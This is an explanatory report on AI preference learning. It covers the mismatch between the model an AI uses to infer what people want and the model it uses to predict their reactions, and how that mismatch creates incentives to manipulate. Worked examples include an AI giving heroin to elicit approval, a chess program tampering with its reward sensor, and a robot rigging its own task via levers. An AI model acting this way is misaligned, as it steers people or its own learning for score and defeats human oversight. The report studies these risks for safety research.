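# When an AI infers what people want with one model of human behaviour and predicts their reactions with another

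## Two uses of a model of human behaviour

In preference learning, a machine estimates what people want from what they do, such as the choices, corrections or ratings they make. Programmers use it when they cannot specify a person's goals in advance. Many such systems also recommend things to people, order for them or help them with tasks. These systems need a model of human behaviour both to infer preferences from past behaviour and to predict how the person will react to each possible action. They can use one model for both purposes or a separate model for each. If two models disagree, the system may be able to predict which of its actions will lead it to a convenient estimate of the person's preferences, and this can reward manipulation.

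*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that illustrates both jobs. It observes what its owner eats, learns their tastes and keeps the kitchen stocked. It reliably reorders milk and finds new foods that the owner turns out to like. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the bags disappear quickly, the pantry orders large ones, then more large ones, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

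The pantry correctly predicts that its owner will empty a large bag left on the shelf. Its mistake is to infer that the owner wants such bags in the house. Kleinberg et al. compare this kind of inference to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long a sound takes to come back, and needs physics to turn that time into a distance, taking into account the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Someone who has only a record of behaviour likewise needs an account of how wants produce behaviour in order to work back to the wants. Real recommender systems often do without such an account. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), they optimise their predictions of clicks and views on the assumption that such behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want.

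The pantry also controls what goes on the shelf. What it buys partly determines what people eat, which it later uses as evidence, so the two jobs cannot be studied entirely separately.

### Inferring what someone wants

A reward function describes what a person wants by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. The AI does not know at the start which reward function is right, so it assigns a probability to each of several candidates. These probabilities are called the prior before the AI sees the person act and the posterior afterwards.

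The classic version of the inference problem is inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained that it is called "inverse" because it starts from actions and produces a reward function, whereas planning starts from a reward function and produces a sequence of actions. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so assuming that a person behaves optimally is not enough to identify what they care about.

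People also make mistakes, and a method that assumes flawless choices has no sensible response to one. Most researchers therefore assume Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options exponentially more often, with random error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to work by Luce in 1959. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, a person with reward function r picks option c with probability

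Q(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person. The number β sets how rational the person is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the choice settles on the best one. Jeon and Milli's formula covers much more than choices from a menu. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who demonstrates a task, pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the robot off, treating each of these as a choice among the things the person could have done.

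The letter Q will stand throughout for the inference model, the assumed link from a person's preferences to their behaviour. (Reinforcement learning uses the same letter for the value of an action, which is a different thing.)

With two options, the formula depends only on the gap between their rewards. Suppose a simplified pantry has put a bag of crisps on the shelf and is considering two candidate reward functions, "treat" and "restraint". Under "treat", eating the crisps is worth one unit more to the owner than leaving them, and under "restraint" it is worth one unit less. With β = 1, the owner eats the crisps with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 under "treat" and 0.269 under "restraint". The prior is 20 per cent for "treat" and 80 per cent for "restraint".

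The owner eats the crisps. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of eating them under that candidate, which gives 0.20 × 0.731 = 0.146 for "treat" and 0.80 × 0.269 = 0.215 for "restraint". Dividing 0.146 by the sum of the two, 0.361, gives the updated probability of "treat", which has doubled from 0.20 to about 0.40.

Changing only β changes how much the same bag raises the probability of "treat". At β = 3 the probability rises from 20 to 83 per cent, and at β = 0 it stays at 20. The pantry recorded the same event each time, so the whole difference comes from an assumption about how wants turn into actions.

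The assumption is still widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's preferences between answers. It also notes that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's true preferences as uniform noise and cannot account for systematic bias. The Doritos owner has such a bias. If the owner wants restraint, the formula never puts the chance of eating above one half, whatever β is, so the model cannot represent someone who wants restraint and still empties nine bags out of ten.

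### Predicting what someone will do

The prediction model, P, forecasts what the person will do after each action the AI might take. Before the pantry orders the bag, for example, it needs P to estimate how likely the owner is to eat it.

It could answer with the model it already has. Averaging Q over the prior gives 0.20 × 0.731 + 0.80 × 0.269 = 0.361. Or it could consult a record of thousands of kitchens, find that owners finish nine such bags out of ten, and forecast 0.90. The second forecast may well be better, and anybody can check it by seeing whether the owner finishes the crisps. Q can't be tested this way, because nobody observes the owner's reward function, so nobody can compare the inferred preferences with the real ones. Designers therefore have good reason to improve P with data while leaving Q as a theoretical assumption.

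### The assistance game

An assistance game formalises the designer's goal from the pantry example. In the game, a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied a forerunner in which an assistant helps a user whose goal it cannot see. The best-known formulation came from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whose title, shortened to CIRL, was the game's first name. Hadfield-Menell regards CIRL as the simplest member of a wider class of assistance games, but later papers, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), often treat the two names as synonyms.

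Two complaints about plain inverse reinforcement learning motivated the game. First, a robot that watches someone's morning, infers a desire for coffee and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will want coffee for itself, when it was meant to make coffee for the person. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there. Someone who knows that a robot is learning might work more slowly, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

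The game begins with a starting state of the world and a reward parameter θ, drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the AI's action aᴿ and θ. The world moves to a new state and the process repeats, with a discount factor making later rewards count for less. Each player follows a policy, a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to situations. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected total reward.

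The AI's payoff is the human's actual reward, whatever the AI currently believes that reward to be. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with RLHF, where a system is rewarded for human approval and can therefore gain by fooling the people who give it. Theorists still use the same basic setup. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) analyses an informed human and an uninformed assistant who repeatedly optimise a common reward. The assistant can learn what the human knows only from the human's actions.

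### One human policy in two places

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a kitchen example that shows how a human policy enters the AI's calculations. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but the robot does not know which. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both score 1 if they make the meal the human wants.

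Before it acts, the robot has to plan, and its plan depends on what the human will do next. Malik and colleagues write the probability of the next step as a product of two factors. One is the physical transition, the way the kitchen changes once both players have acted. The other is the human policy π(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ), the probability that a human who wants recipe θ takes action aᴴ when the kitchen is in state x and the robot does aᴿ. The robot does not know θ, so it averages over its current probabilities b(θ):

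forecast of aᴴ = Σ b(θ) · π(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ).

Then the human reaches for a tomato, and the robot has to learn from it. It multiplies its probability for each recipe by the chance that someone who wanted that recipe would have reached for a tomato, and rescales:

new b(θ) = b(θ) · π(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · π(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ′).

Soup becomes more likely, since someone making a sandwich has little use for tomatoes. The denominator of this second formula is the forecast from the first. In the crisps example, 0.361 was both the pantry's forecast that the owner would eat the bag and the number it divided by when it updated. The standard formulation therefore uses a single π in both places, so P and Q are the same. The earlier formulation by Fern and colleagues does this too. There, the user's policy determines how the situation develops after each move by the assistant, and the user's actions are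 the assistant's evidence about the hidden goal.

If the human always acts the same way given the state and θ, the AI can treat the human as part of its environment, and its task reduces to an ordinary planning problem with one hidden variable. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this observation to Shah and co-authors in 2020. But a real person may not follow a fixed policy, and one who anticipates the AI's behaviour is harder to handle. Malik and colleagues explain that such a person's choices depend on what the AI plans to do later, while the AI's plan depends on those choices. Lazarski and Fisac add that the meaning of any single human action then depends on the entire human policy, because that policy determines how likely the action was under each goal. Both versions of the game use one human policy for both forecasting and learning, but an assistant built from separate parts may use a different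 policy for each.

### Manipulation, and three faults to keep apart

Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed definitions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The argument about P and Q is mainly about incentives. In Carroll and colleagues' informal sense, an AI has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. It may still fail to act on the incentive because it lacks the data or ability.

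In this report, manipulation means that an AI selects an action because it changes what a person does, believes or wants in a way that raises the AI's own score, where the gain does not come from serving what the person wants. Manipulation need not be secret or proven harmful. The definition also excludes much harmless influence. An AI pantry that asks "shall I get crisps?" changes both what its owner does next and its own estimate, but it gains by shopping better for the owner. A pantry that fills the shelf with crisps so that the owner will eat them and it can conclude that the owner is easy to please is manipulating.

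Three different faults can lead a preference-learning system astray, and they call for different remedies.

Manipulating people can help an AI achieve its objective even when it uses a single, accurate model of human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that maximises engagement by steering users into a long video series, which they keep watching after losing interest because they feel they have already put time into it. A more accurate model of human psychology would make the recommender better at this. The problem comes from what the system optimises and how much power it has over the user.

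A misspecified model of a person is a false one, whether or not a second model differs from it. The original solution to the assistance game carried this risk because, as Malik and colleagues note, the robot's policy was optimal only for a perfectly rational human. The fault is easy to see in the notation of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), where a music service tries to tell whether a listener wants calm music to work to or songs by a favourite but distracting singer. There, f stands for the listener's real habits of engaging with what the service plays, and f′ for the habits the service assumes when it updates its beliefs. Shirali sets the two equal, reasoning that modern platforms have enough data to infer how their users behave. If they were unequal, the service would be wrong about the listener in both its forecasts and its inferences,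 even though it uses the same model, f′, for both.

Model mismatch means that P and Q give different probabilities for the same human response to the same AI action. The pantry that forecasts 0.90 from its records and updates as though the figure were 0.361 has a mismatch. Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) raised the problem for both inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, though other researchers disputed whether it applies to assistance games. Two models that disagree cannot both be true, so every mismatch involves at least one misspecified model. But a model can be misspecified without a mismatch, as the music service shows. An engineer can find a mismatch by comparing P with Q on a computer, whereas finding a misspecified model takes evidence about the person.

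A sensible-looking repair can therefore replace one fault with another. Suppose a pantry uses Boltzmann rationality for both jobs and forecasts badly, so its engineer replaces only the forecaster, with one fitted to real eating records. The forecasts improve, but the pantry now predicts with an accurate P while still inferring what people want with the same false Q.

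## A worked example: predicting with one model and inferring with another

A precise description of an agent with an accurate P and a false Q appeared in September 2016, in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. Armstrong had already argued in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) that when an agent learns its values while already acting, its current values have ample opportunity to affect which values it acquires next. The 2016 post applied this concern to inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. Armstrong argued that if an AI models a person as perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate what the person does, it can force the person to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

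Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who comments as "jessicata", thought this was wrong, because an assistance game treats the person's reward function as a historical fact. In the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the game fixes the reward parameter θ before either player moves, and nothing the AI does can change it. Armstrong replied that someone who has just had heroin forced on them may well confirm that they want it, and an AI that assumes people choose rationally has to believe them. Taylor agreed that this would happen once the AI had given the heroin. But she argued that an AI with that assumption would not predict the confirmation beforehand, so it would have no reason to give the heroin in order to obtain it. She supported this with a small numerical example and, a few comments later, wrote out a formula for the agent that Armstrong seemed to have in mind.

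### One model in both roles

In Taylor's example, an AI decides whether to give a person heroin, and the person then says whether they like it. The AI starts with a 40 per cent probability that the person likes heroin and 60 per cent that they dislike it. Receiving heroin is worth +5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who dislikes it, and going without is worth 0 to both. Under Q, the person's report is correct 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have had the drug.

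Suppose the AI uses Q for both jobs. It forecasts the answer "I like it" with probability

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44.

The 0.32 comes from people who like heroin and say so, and the 0.12 from people who dislike it and report wrongly. If the AI hears this answer, its probability that the person likes heroin rises to 0.32/0.44 = 0.73, and it values having given the drug at 5 × 0.73 − 5 × 0.27 = +2.27. If it hears "I don't like it", the probability falls to 0.08/0.56 = 0.14 and the value to −3.57. Weighting the two values by how likely the AI thinks each answer is gives

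0.44 × 2.27 − 0.56 × 3.57 = −1.

Withholding heroin scores 0, so the AI withholds it.

The prior alone gives the same −1, since 0.40 × 5 − 0.60 × 5 = −1. The figures match because the AI's average posterior, 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14, comes to 0.40, the same as its prior. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the average posterior an agent expects must equal its prior, whatever it does. The AI also doesn't need to drug anyone to find out what they like. As Taylor noted, it gains the same information either way, because under Q, a sober report is exactly as reliable as a drugged one.

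The example depends on a poor forecast, as Taylor acknowledged, because the AI expects that a person on heroin will usually say they don't like it. Taylor asked whether Armstrong was concerned that a model with such bad predictions would eventually be replaced. Armstrong replied that the AI in the argument could predict what giving the heroin would do.

### The scoring formula

Taylor then reconstructed the agent as follows. As before, the AI takes an action a, the person responds with h, and the world ends up in state w. The letter r stands for a candidate reward function.

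score(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_w P(w | a, h) · Σᵣ Q(r | h, a) · r(w)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last term, r(w), is how good the outcome w is according to the candidate r. The AI doesn't know which candidate is correct, so it averages r(w) over all of them, using the weights Q(r | h, a). These weights are its posterior. It computes them with the same Bayesian update that the pantry made when its owner ate the crisps, using Q for the probability of the response under each candidate. The average is the AI's estimate of how good w is, made after the person has responded.

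The other two terms are forecasts. P(w | a, h) is the probability that the world ends up in state w, given what the AI and the person did. P(h | a) is the probability that the person responds to action a with h. The AI weights its later opinions by these forecasts and takes the action with the highest score.

To update, the AI divides by Q's own forecast of the response. In an assistance game this forecast equals P(h | a), but Taylor's formula doesn't require the two to be equal. An action can therefore raise the score either by leading to a better outcome or by leading to a response that makes the AI rate the same outcome more highly.

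### Two models

If P is instead accurate about the drug and predicts "I like it" with certainty, and the rest of the heroin example stays the same, only the favourable answer counts. Q has not changed, so the posterior after that answer is still 0.32/0.44 = 0.73, and giving heroin scores +2.27. Withholding it still scores 0, so the AI gives the heroin.

Giving heroin to someone who dislikes it scores −5, and under the AI's prior such a person is more likely than one who likes it. If P is right, everyone who receives the drug says they like it, so the answer carries no information. A correct update would leave the probability that the person likes heroin at 0.40 and the value of giving it at −1. The AI's score is too high by 3.27, which is the difference between the two models' probabilities for the favourable answer (1 − 0.44 = 0.56) multiplied by the difference between the values the AI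 assigns after each answer (2.27 − (−3.57) = 5.84). A product of the same kind limits the error in larger problems.

P does not have to be certain for the choice to change. Write p for the probability that P gives to "I like it" after heroin. Using exact fractions, the favourable answer is worth 25/11 and the unfavourable one −25/7, so giving heroin scores

p × 25/11 − (1 − p) × 25/7.

This is above zero when 7p > 11(1 − p), which means when p is greater than 11/18, or about 0.61.

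| P's forecast of "I like it" after heroin | Average posterior that the person likes heroin | Score for giving heroin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (same as Q) | 0.40 | −1.00 | Withhold |
| 0.61 (11/18) | 0.50 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | +1.10 | Give |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | +2.27 | Give |

The second column shows the source of the change. At the threshold, the AI expects to end up, on average, exactly undecided about whether the person likes heroin. Beyond it, the AI expects to become convinced that they do, even though it currently believes the opposite and has no evidence yet.

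The reliability Q assigns to the person's reports matters as much as what P predicts. If Q treated reports as correct only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable answer would raise the probability only from 0.40 to 0.50, and no forecast could make heroin score above zero. If Q treated reports as infallible, a certain forecast of "I like it" would give heroin the full +5. So the incentive is strongest in a system that treats whatever people tell it as true and predicts well what they can be brought to say.

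A mismatch need not change the AI's choice. The pantry forecast a 0.90 probability that the owner would eat the crisps, while Q gave 0.361. If an empty shelf and an uneaten bag both count as 0, the pantry values an eaten bag at −0.19, because it gives "treat" a probability of only 0.40 even after the owner eats the crisps. Buying crisps then scores −0.07 with Q in both roles and −0.17 with the better forecast. The mismatch lowers the score slightly, but the pantry would not buy the crisps in either case. The heroin case goes wrong because the AI can cause a response that pushes its estimate past the break-even point.

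### The objections in 2016

Taylor did not present this agent as a good or realistic design. Taylor wrote that if Armstrong meant this agent, it looked "really weird" and was inconsistent with the literature on inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. Armstrong would then be criticising a model that, as far as Taylor knew, no one had advocated as a good way to learn human values.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher in the thread, similarly objected that there would usually be a single model, in which the person's values are a hidden cause of what they do. He had described such a model in an essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In his example, a robot has to deliver an item, and it assigns a 60 per cent probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40 per cent to the office. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. One route home passes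 the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would correct the robot if it were going to the wrong place. A simple algorithm that adopts the most likely reward function and maximises it will avoid the restaurant, because a correction could only divert the robot from maximising that function.

One of the essay's two remedies is to choose a joint probability distribution over the user's preferences and everything the robot might observe, then score plans by the robot's final posterior. If the user is sure to speak up, passing the restaurant scores 1 and the detour scores 0.6, so the robot passes the restaurant, where the user can correct it. Taylor's formula also scores actions by a future posterior. Christiano's robot can do this safely because it uses the same joint distribution to interpret a correction and to predict how likely that correction is.

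Christiano's most sweeping objection applied even to completely misspecified models. Suppose a designer assumes that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does. Suppose also that the AI could easily get someone to say it, and that death is easier to provide than what the person really wants. Christiano thought the AI still wouldn't try to elicit the statement. He argued that it could learn something from the statement only if it failed to recognise that its own action had produced it, in which case it would have no reason to take the action for the sake of the statement. He wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

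For an agent with one model and fixed preferences, the argument is sound, and the score of −1 is an example. Taylor's agent is an intermediate case, because P includes the drug's effect on the answer and Q leaves it out. P and Q each follow the rules of probability, but no single probability distribution yields both, and in that sense the whole system is not a Bayesian agent. Christiano had allowed for something like this, writing that the behaviour could appear if designers dictated directly how the AI should update on what it observes, or if they made the person's preferences depend on the AI's actions. Relative to P, Q is a dictated rule of the first kind. Christiano did not expect anyone to build either.

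Christiano also made a practical objection, arguing that an AI with a bad Q will perform badly anyway and that adding a second model did not sound like a promising cure. The heroin example supports this, because the AI did no harm with the bad Q alone and became dangerous when it also had the accurate P. But the AI with one model was harmless partly by luck. If its prior had given a 60 per cent chance that the person liked heroin, it would have given them heroin too, at a score of +1.

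### An earlier agent of the same form

Everitt and Hutter (2016) used a formula of this form four months before the exchange, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that treat their reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent forecasts states and rewards with one distribution, B, and infers the utility function with another, C. It scores an action by averaging, over B's forecasts, how good the outcome will look under C's posterior. This is the same as Taylor's agent, with B as P and C as Q.

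The paper's example is a chess program that can steer towards a neutral position or a lost one, and can also tamper with its own reward sensor. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which values losing at −1, and 1/3 to a wrong one, which values losing at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. Suppose the program plans to lose on purpose and fix the sensor so that it always reads +1. The predictive model, B, gives that reading probability 1. The inference model, C, leaves out the tampering, so under C a reward of +1 in a lost position is possible only if losing is good. The posterior probability of the wrong utility function therefore rises to 1, and the plan scores +1, although losing is worth −1/3 under the prior. The program chooses this plan because the neutral position scores only 0.

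Everitt and Hutter expected the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which fits their framework once a person's actions replace the reward signal. Their remedy, which drew on a principle from Armstrong's 2015 paper, was to let the agent take only actions after which B and C agree on the probability of every possible reward. They proved that this removes the incentive to tamper. The analogous rule would forbid the heroin, because P gives the favourable answer a probability of 1 and Q gives it 0.44. Taylor was right that nobody had recommended the unconstrained agent, since Everitt and Hutter defined it to show what goes wrong. But they were warning about a risk they saw in the most straightforward versions of existing proposals, so the design is less outlandish than the thread suggests.

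### Armstrong's denial

Replying to Taylor, Armstrong rejected the reconstruction and described a simpler Q, under which the human always takes the optimal action. P forecasts that the person will take more heroin if the AI gives them some and will not take any otherwise. Armstrong wrote that P and Q seem to contradict each other only because the reader is judging with a different model of human preferences, Q′. Under Q, both forecasts fit a reward function in which the person likes heroin if someone forces it on them. The condition could even be some unrelated event X that happens when the AI forces the heroin on them and not otherwise.

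Armstrong's intended argument therefore needs only one false model, not a disagreement between P and Q. The model must be flexible enough to explain any behaviour as rational by using a compound reward function of the form "want this if event E happens, otherwise want that". Armstrong worked this version out in *Heroin model* (2016), which opens by saying that a conversation with "Jessica" had shown that people were not understanding the point. Taylor constructed the agent that changes its mind at 11/18, and Armstrong never defended that agent as a reading of the original post.

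Armstrong continued to treat P and Q as separate, describing P in a later comment as purely a predictor of behaviour and useless for working out what people value. Q contains the assumptions about rationality, noise, bias and knowledge needed to infer values from observed or predicted behaviour. Christiano asked why the AI would not also plan with Q if Q also describes how people behave, and whether anyone had proposed using two models in this way. Christiano accepted that the approach might be interesting or useful, but called it "an unusual architecture that requires some discussion". Nobody in the thread replied.

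Armstrong later adopted a general formula with much the same structure. In *Reward function learning*, the agent's value function weights each possible history by its probability, then weights the candidate reward functions by a learning process that the designer defines separately. In the paper's running example, a household robot can cook two pizzas or wash away some mud, and it can reach two levers that determine which of these was its task. Its best plan initially is to cook the pizzas and then go to the lever that makes cooking the task. This plan scores 0.8, while doing both jobs and leaving the levers alone scores 0.6.

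## What can be proved about steering one's own learning

In the heroin example, the AI's average posterior rose from 0.40 to 0.73 when an accurate P replaced Q's forecast. A short calculation shows that this cannot happen to an AI with a single model, and another gives a limit on how far a mismatch between P and Q can move the score.

### The average posterior when P and Q agree

Take any action a. Under Q, the probability of a response h is its average over the candidate reward functions:

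Q(h | a) = Σᵣ Q(r) · Q(h | r, a).

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

Q(r | h, a) = Q(r) · Q(h | r, a) / Q(h | a).

An AI that forecasts responses with P expects an average posterior of Σₕ P(h | a) · Q(r | h, a). If P(h | a) = Q(h | a), the forecast cancels the denominator, which leaves

Σₕ Q(r) · Q(h | r, a) = Q(r),

because for each r the probabilities of all the possible responses add up to 1. The right-hand side is the prior, and a has dropped out of it. No question, gift or threat can change what the AI expects to believe on average. The only assumption is that the AI's choice of action is not itself evidence about what the person wants, so that the prior is the same for every a.

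Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which illustrates a violation with witch trials. Spee, a confessor to many accused witches, noticed that if a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they decided that the devil had detained her. Such an accuser knows before seeing what she does that he will become more confident of her guilt. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) expresses the intuition differently, saying that merely thinking about what one might observe adds no information and so should not change the prior.

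The heroin AI's reasoning looks better than the accusers', because "I like it" raises its estimate and "I don't like it" lowers it, but P assigns no probability to the second answer.

Researchers can also use the rule to test a system. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies it to language-model agents by checking whether an agent's current beliefs predict the direction of its next update. According to the paper, noise in the measured beliefs makes even a perfectly rational agent seem to over-react, because when one reading is too high by chance, the next tends to be lower.

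### How far a mismatch can move the score

The following derivation comes from no published source and needs only Taylor's scoring formula. Write V(h, a) for the value that the AI assigns after seeing response h to action a. The score of a is then Σₕ P(h | a) · V(h, a). If the AI forecast responses with Q instead, the score would be Σₕ Q(h | a) · V(h, a). Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the mismatch:

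shift = Σₕ [P(h | a) − Q(h | a)] · V(h, a).

P and Q each add up to 1, so whatever probability P adds to some responses it must take from others. The amount moved is the total variation distance between them, d = ½ Σₕ |P(h | a) − Q(h | a)|. The score rises most if all of it moves from the response with the lowest value to the one with the highest. Therefore

|shift| ≤ d · (highest V − lowest V).

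In the heroin example, the bound is 0.56 × 5.84 = 3.27, which equals the whole shift. The bound is always exact when there are only two responses, but it can be loose when there are more. If P and Q disagree only about whether someone will say "I like it" or "I love it", and the AI draws the same conclusion from either response, d may be large even though the score does not change.

The same argument, with the posterior in place of V, limits how much the belief can change. For heroin this gives 0.56 × (0.73 − 0.14) = 0.33, which is the rise in belief from 0.40 to 0.73.

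A large mismatch between the two forecasts is harmless if the person's response has little effect on the value of the outcome. The pantry's forecasts, 0.90 and 0.361, are almost as far apart as the heroin AI's, but its values after a bag is eaten and after one is left uneaten differ by only 0.19, so the mismatch changes the score by 0.10.

Part of a shift may come from better forecasting. Suppose an AI leaves an umbrella by the door, and staying dry is worth 1 under every candidate reward function. If Q gives a 50 per cent chance that the person takes the umbrella and P correctly gives 90 per cent, the score rises by 0.4. The AI learns nothing about the person's preferences from the response, so the whole rise comes from correcting the forecast. In the heroin example, the answer comes after the drug and doesn't alter the outcome, so the whole 3.27 comes from the change in the AI's opinion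 of what the person wants.

Both effects occur in the crisps example. Under the prior, an eaten bag is worth 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, and the better forecast adds 0.54 to the probability of eating, which lowers the pantry's expected value by 0.32. But the pantry also expects to value the eaten bag at −0.19 once it has seen the owner eat it, and this higher valuation adds back 0.22. The net change is the −0.10 above. Whether the 0.22 is justified depends on whether the extra eating comes from people who want crisps, which an engineer cannot determine from a record of what people eat. Measuring a shift is therefore not enough to measure manipulation.

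### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, proved more general results about agents that act over many steps and need not follow Bayes' rule when they learn what to value. Their agent takes actions and receives observations for a fixed number of steps, and the complete record is its history. The programmer supplies a learning process, a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions for every complete history. The agent has its own prior over environments, where an environment determines how likely each observation is after each action. It chooses the plan that maximises

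Σ P(history | plan) · Σᵣ P(r | history) · r(history),

where the first sum runs over histories. This has the form of Taylor's score. The prior over environments supplies the forecasts, as P did, and the learning process supplies the final opinion, as Q did.

A learning process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over its final probabilities, is the same for every plan. This is conservation of expected evidence again. A process that fails this condition is riggable.

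Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires that each environment fix the probability of each reward function in advance, and that the agent's final beliefs about the reward functions be the average of those probabilities over the environments it still considers possible. The agent can then only learn facts that its actions did not create. An assistance game with one human model meets this condition because the person's reward parameter is such a fact.

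The paper's running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer settles the choice. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose first that the parents agree and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The process is then uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals which of two worlds the child lives in.

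Now suppose the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable because the child can pick a career by picking which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1.

An intermediate case is a child who thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent does not affect the average and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. To see why, suppose the right career were a fact about the world, and consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while that world is still possible, so banking must be right in that world. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so medicine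 must be right there too, which is a contradiction.

A learning procedure can sound sensible and still be riggable. Armstrong's summary of the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one honest and one a liar. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, it may learn the wrong thing, but it has not chosen what it learns. If it first works out which guard is honest and adopts an answer only once it is sure, the process is riggable. Suppose the AI is nearly sure the red guard is honest and would say "cake", but death is easier to provide. It gains by stopping its enquiries before it is sure, or by taking control of the guard before asking. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable.

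Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the same cancellation as in the proof above. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The construction may require a larger set of environments, some impossible in practice.

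A follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), explains the converse by imagining a ghost that has its own view of the child's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and answers for them. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, as it would if the four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, but now both answers depend on a single fact, the ghost's view. Nothing the child observes can distinguish the two cases.

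The equivalence is weaker than it sounds. In the paper's construction for the four combinations, if both parents would say "banker", the "fact" is a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If the parents disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages the two and gets exactly the banker's reward function, so the algebra works. But the first reward function penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent meant to advise.

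The follow-up post adds that unriggable but influenceable processes are unstable. Suppose the child finds the father's diary and now thinks he is 80 per cent likely to say "doctor", while the mother is still at 50 per cent. Asking the mother is then worth 5.5 and asking the father 2.8, so true information alone has made the process riggable. In the ghost's house, a diary changes the forecast for both parents equally.

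### Accepting a loss under every candidate reward

Giving heroin is a bad bet under the AI's prior, but it is still right if the person likes heroin. A riggable learner may do something that is wrong whatever the person wants. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the child who knows that the parents disagree, by subtracting 1 from both careers' rewards if the child asks the mother. Asking the father would then be better under either reward function, by 10 to 9 under the banker's and 1 to 0 under the doctor's. The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to becoming a banker with a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to becoming a doctor with a reward of 1.

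They proved that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. For each candidate, there is a threshold above anything the worse plan can yield and below anything the better plan can yield. The average reward function is the same for both plans, so the average threshold is too. The worse plan scores below that average threshold and the better plan scores above it, so the agent never prefers the worse plan.

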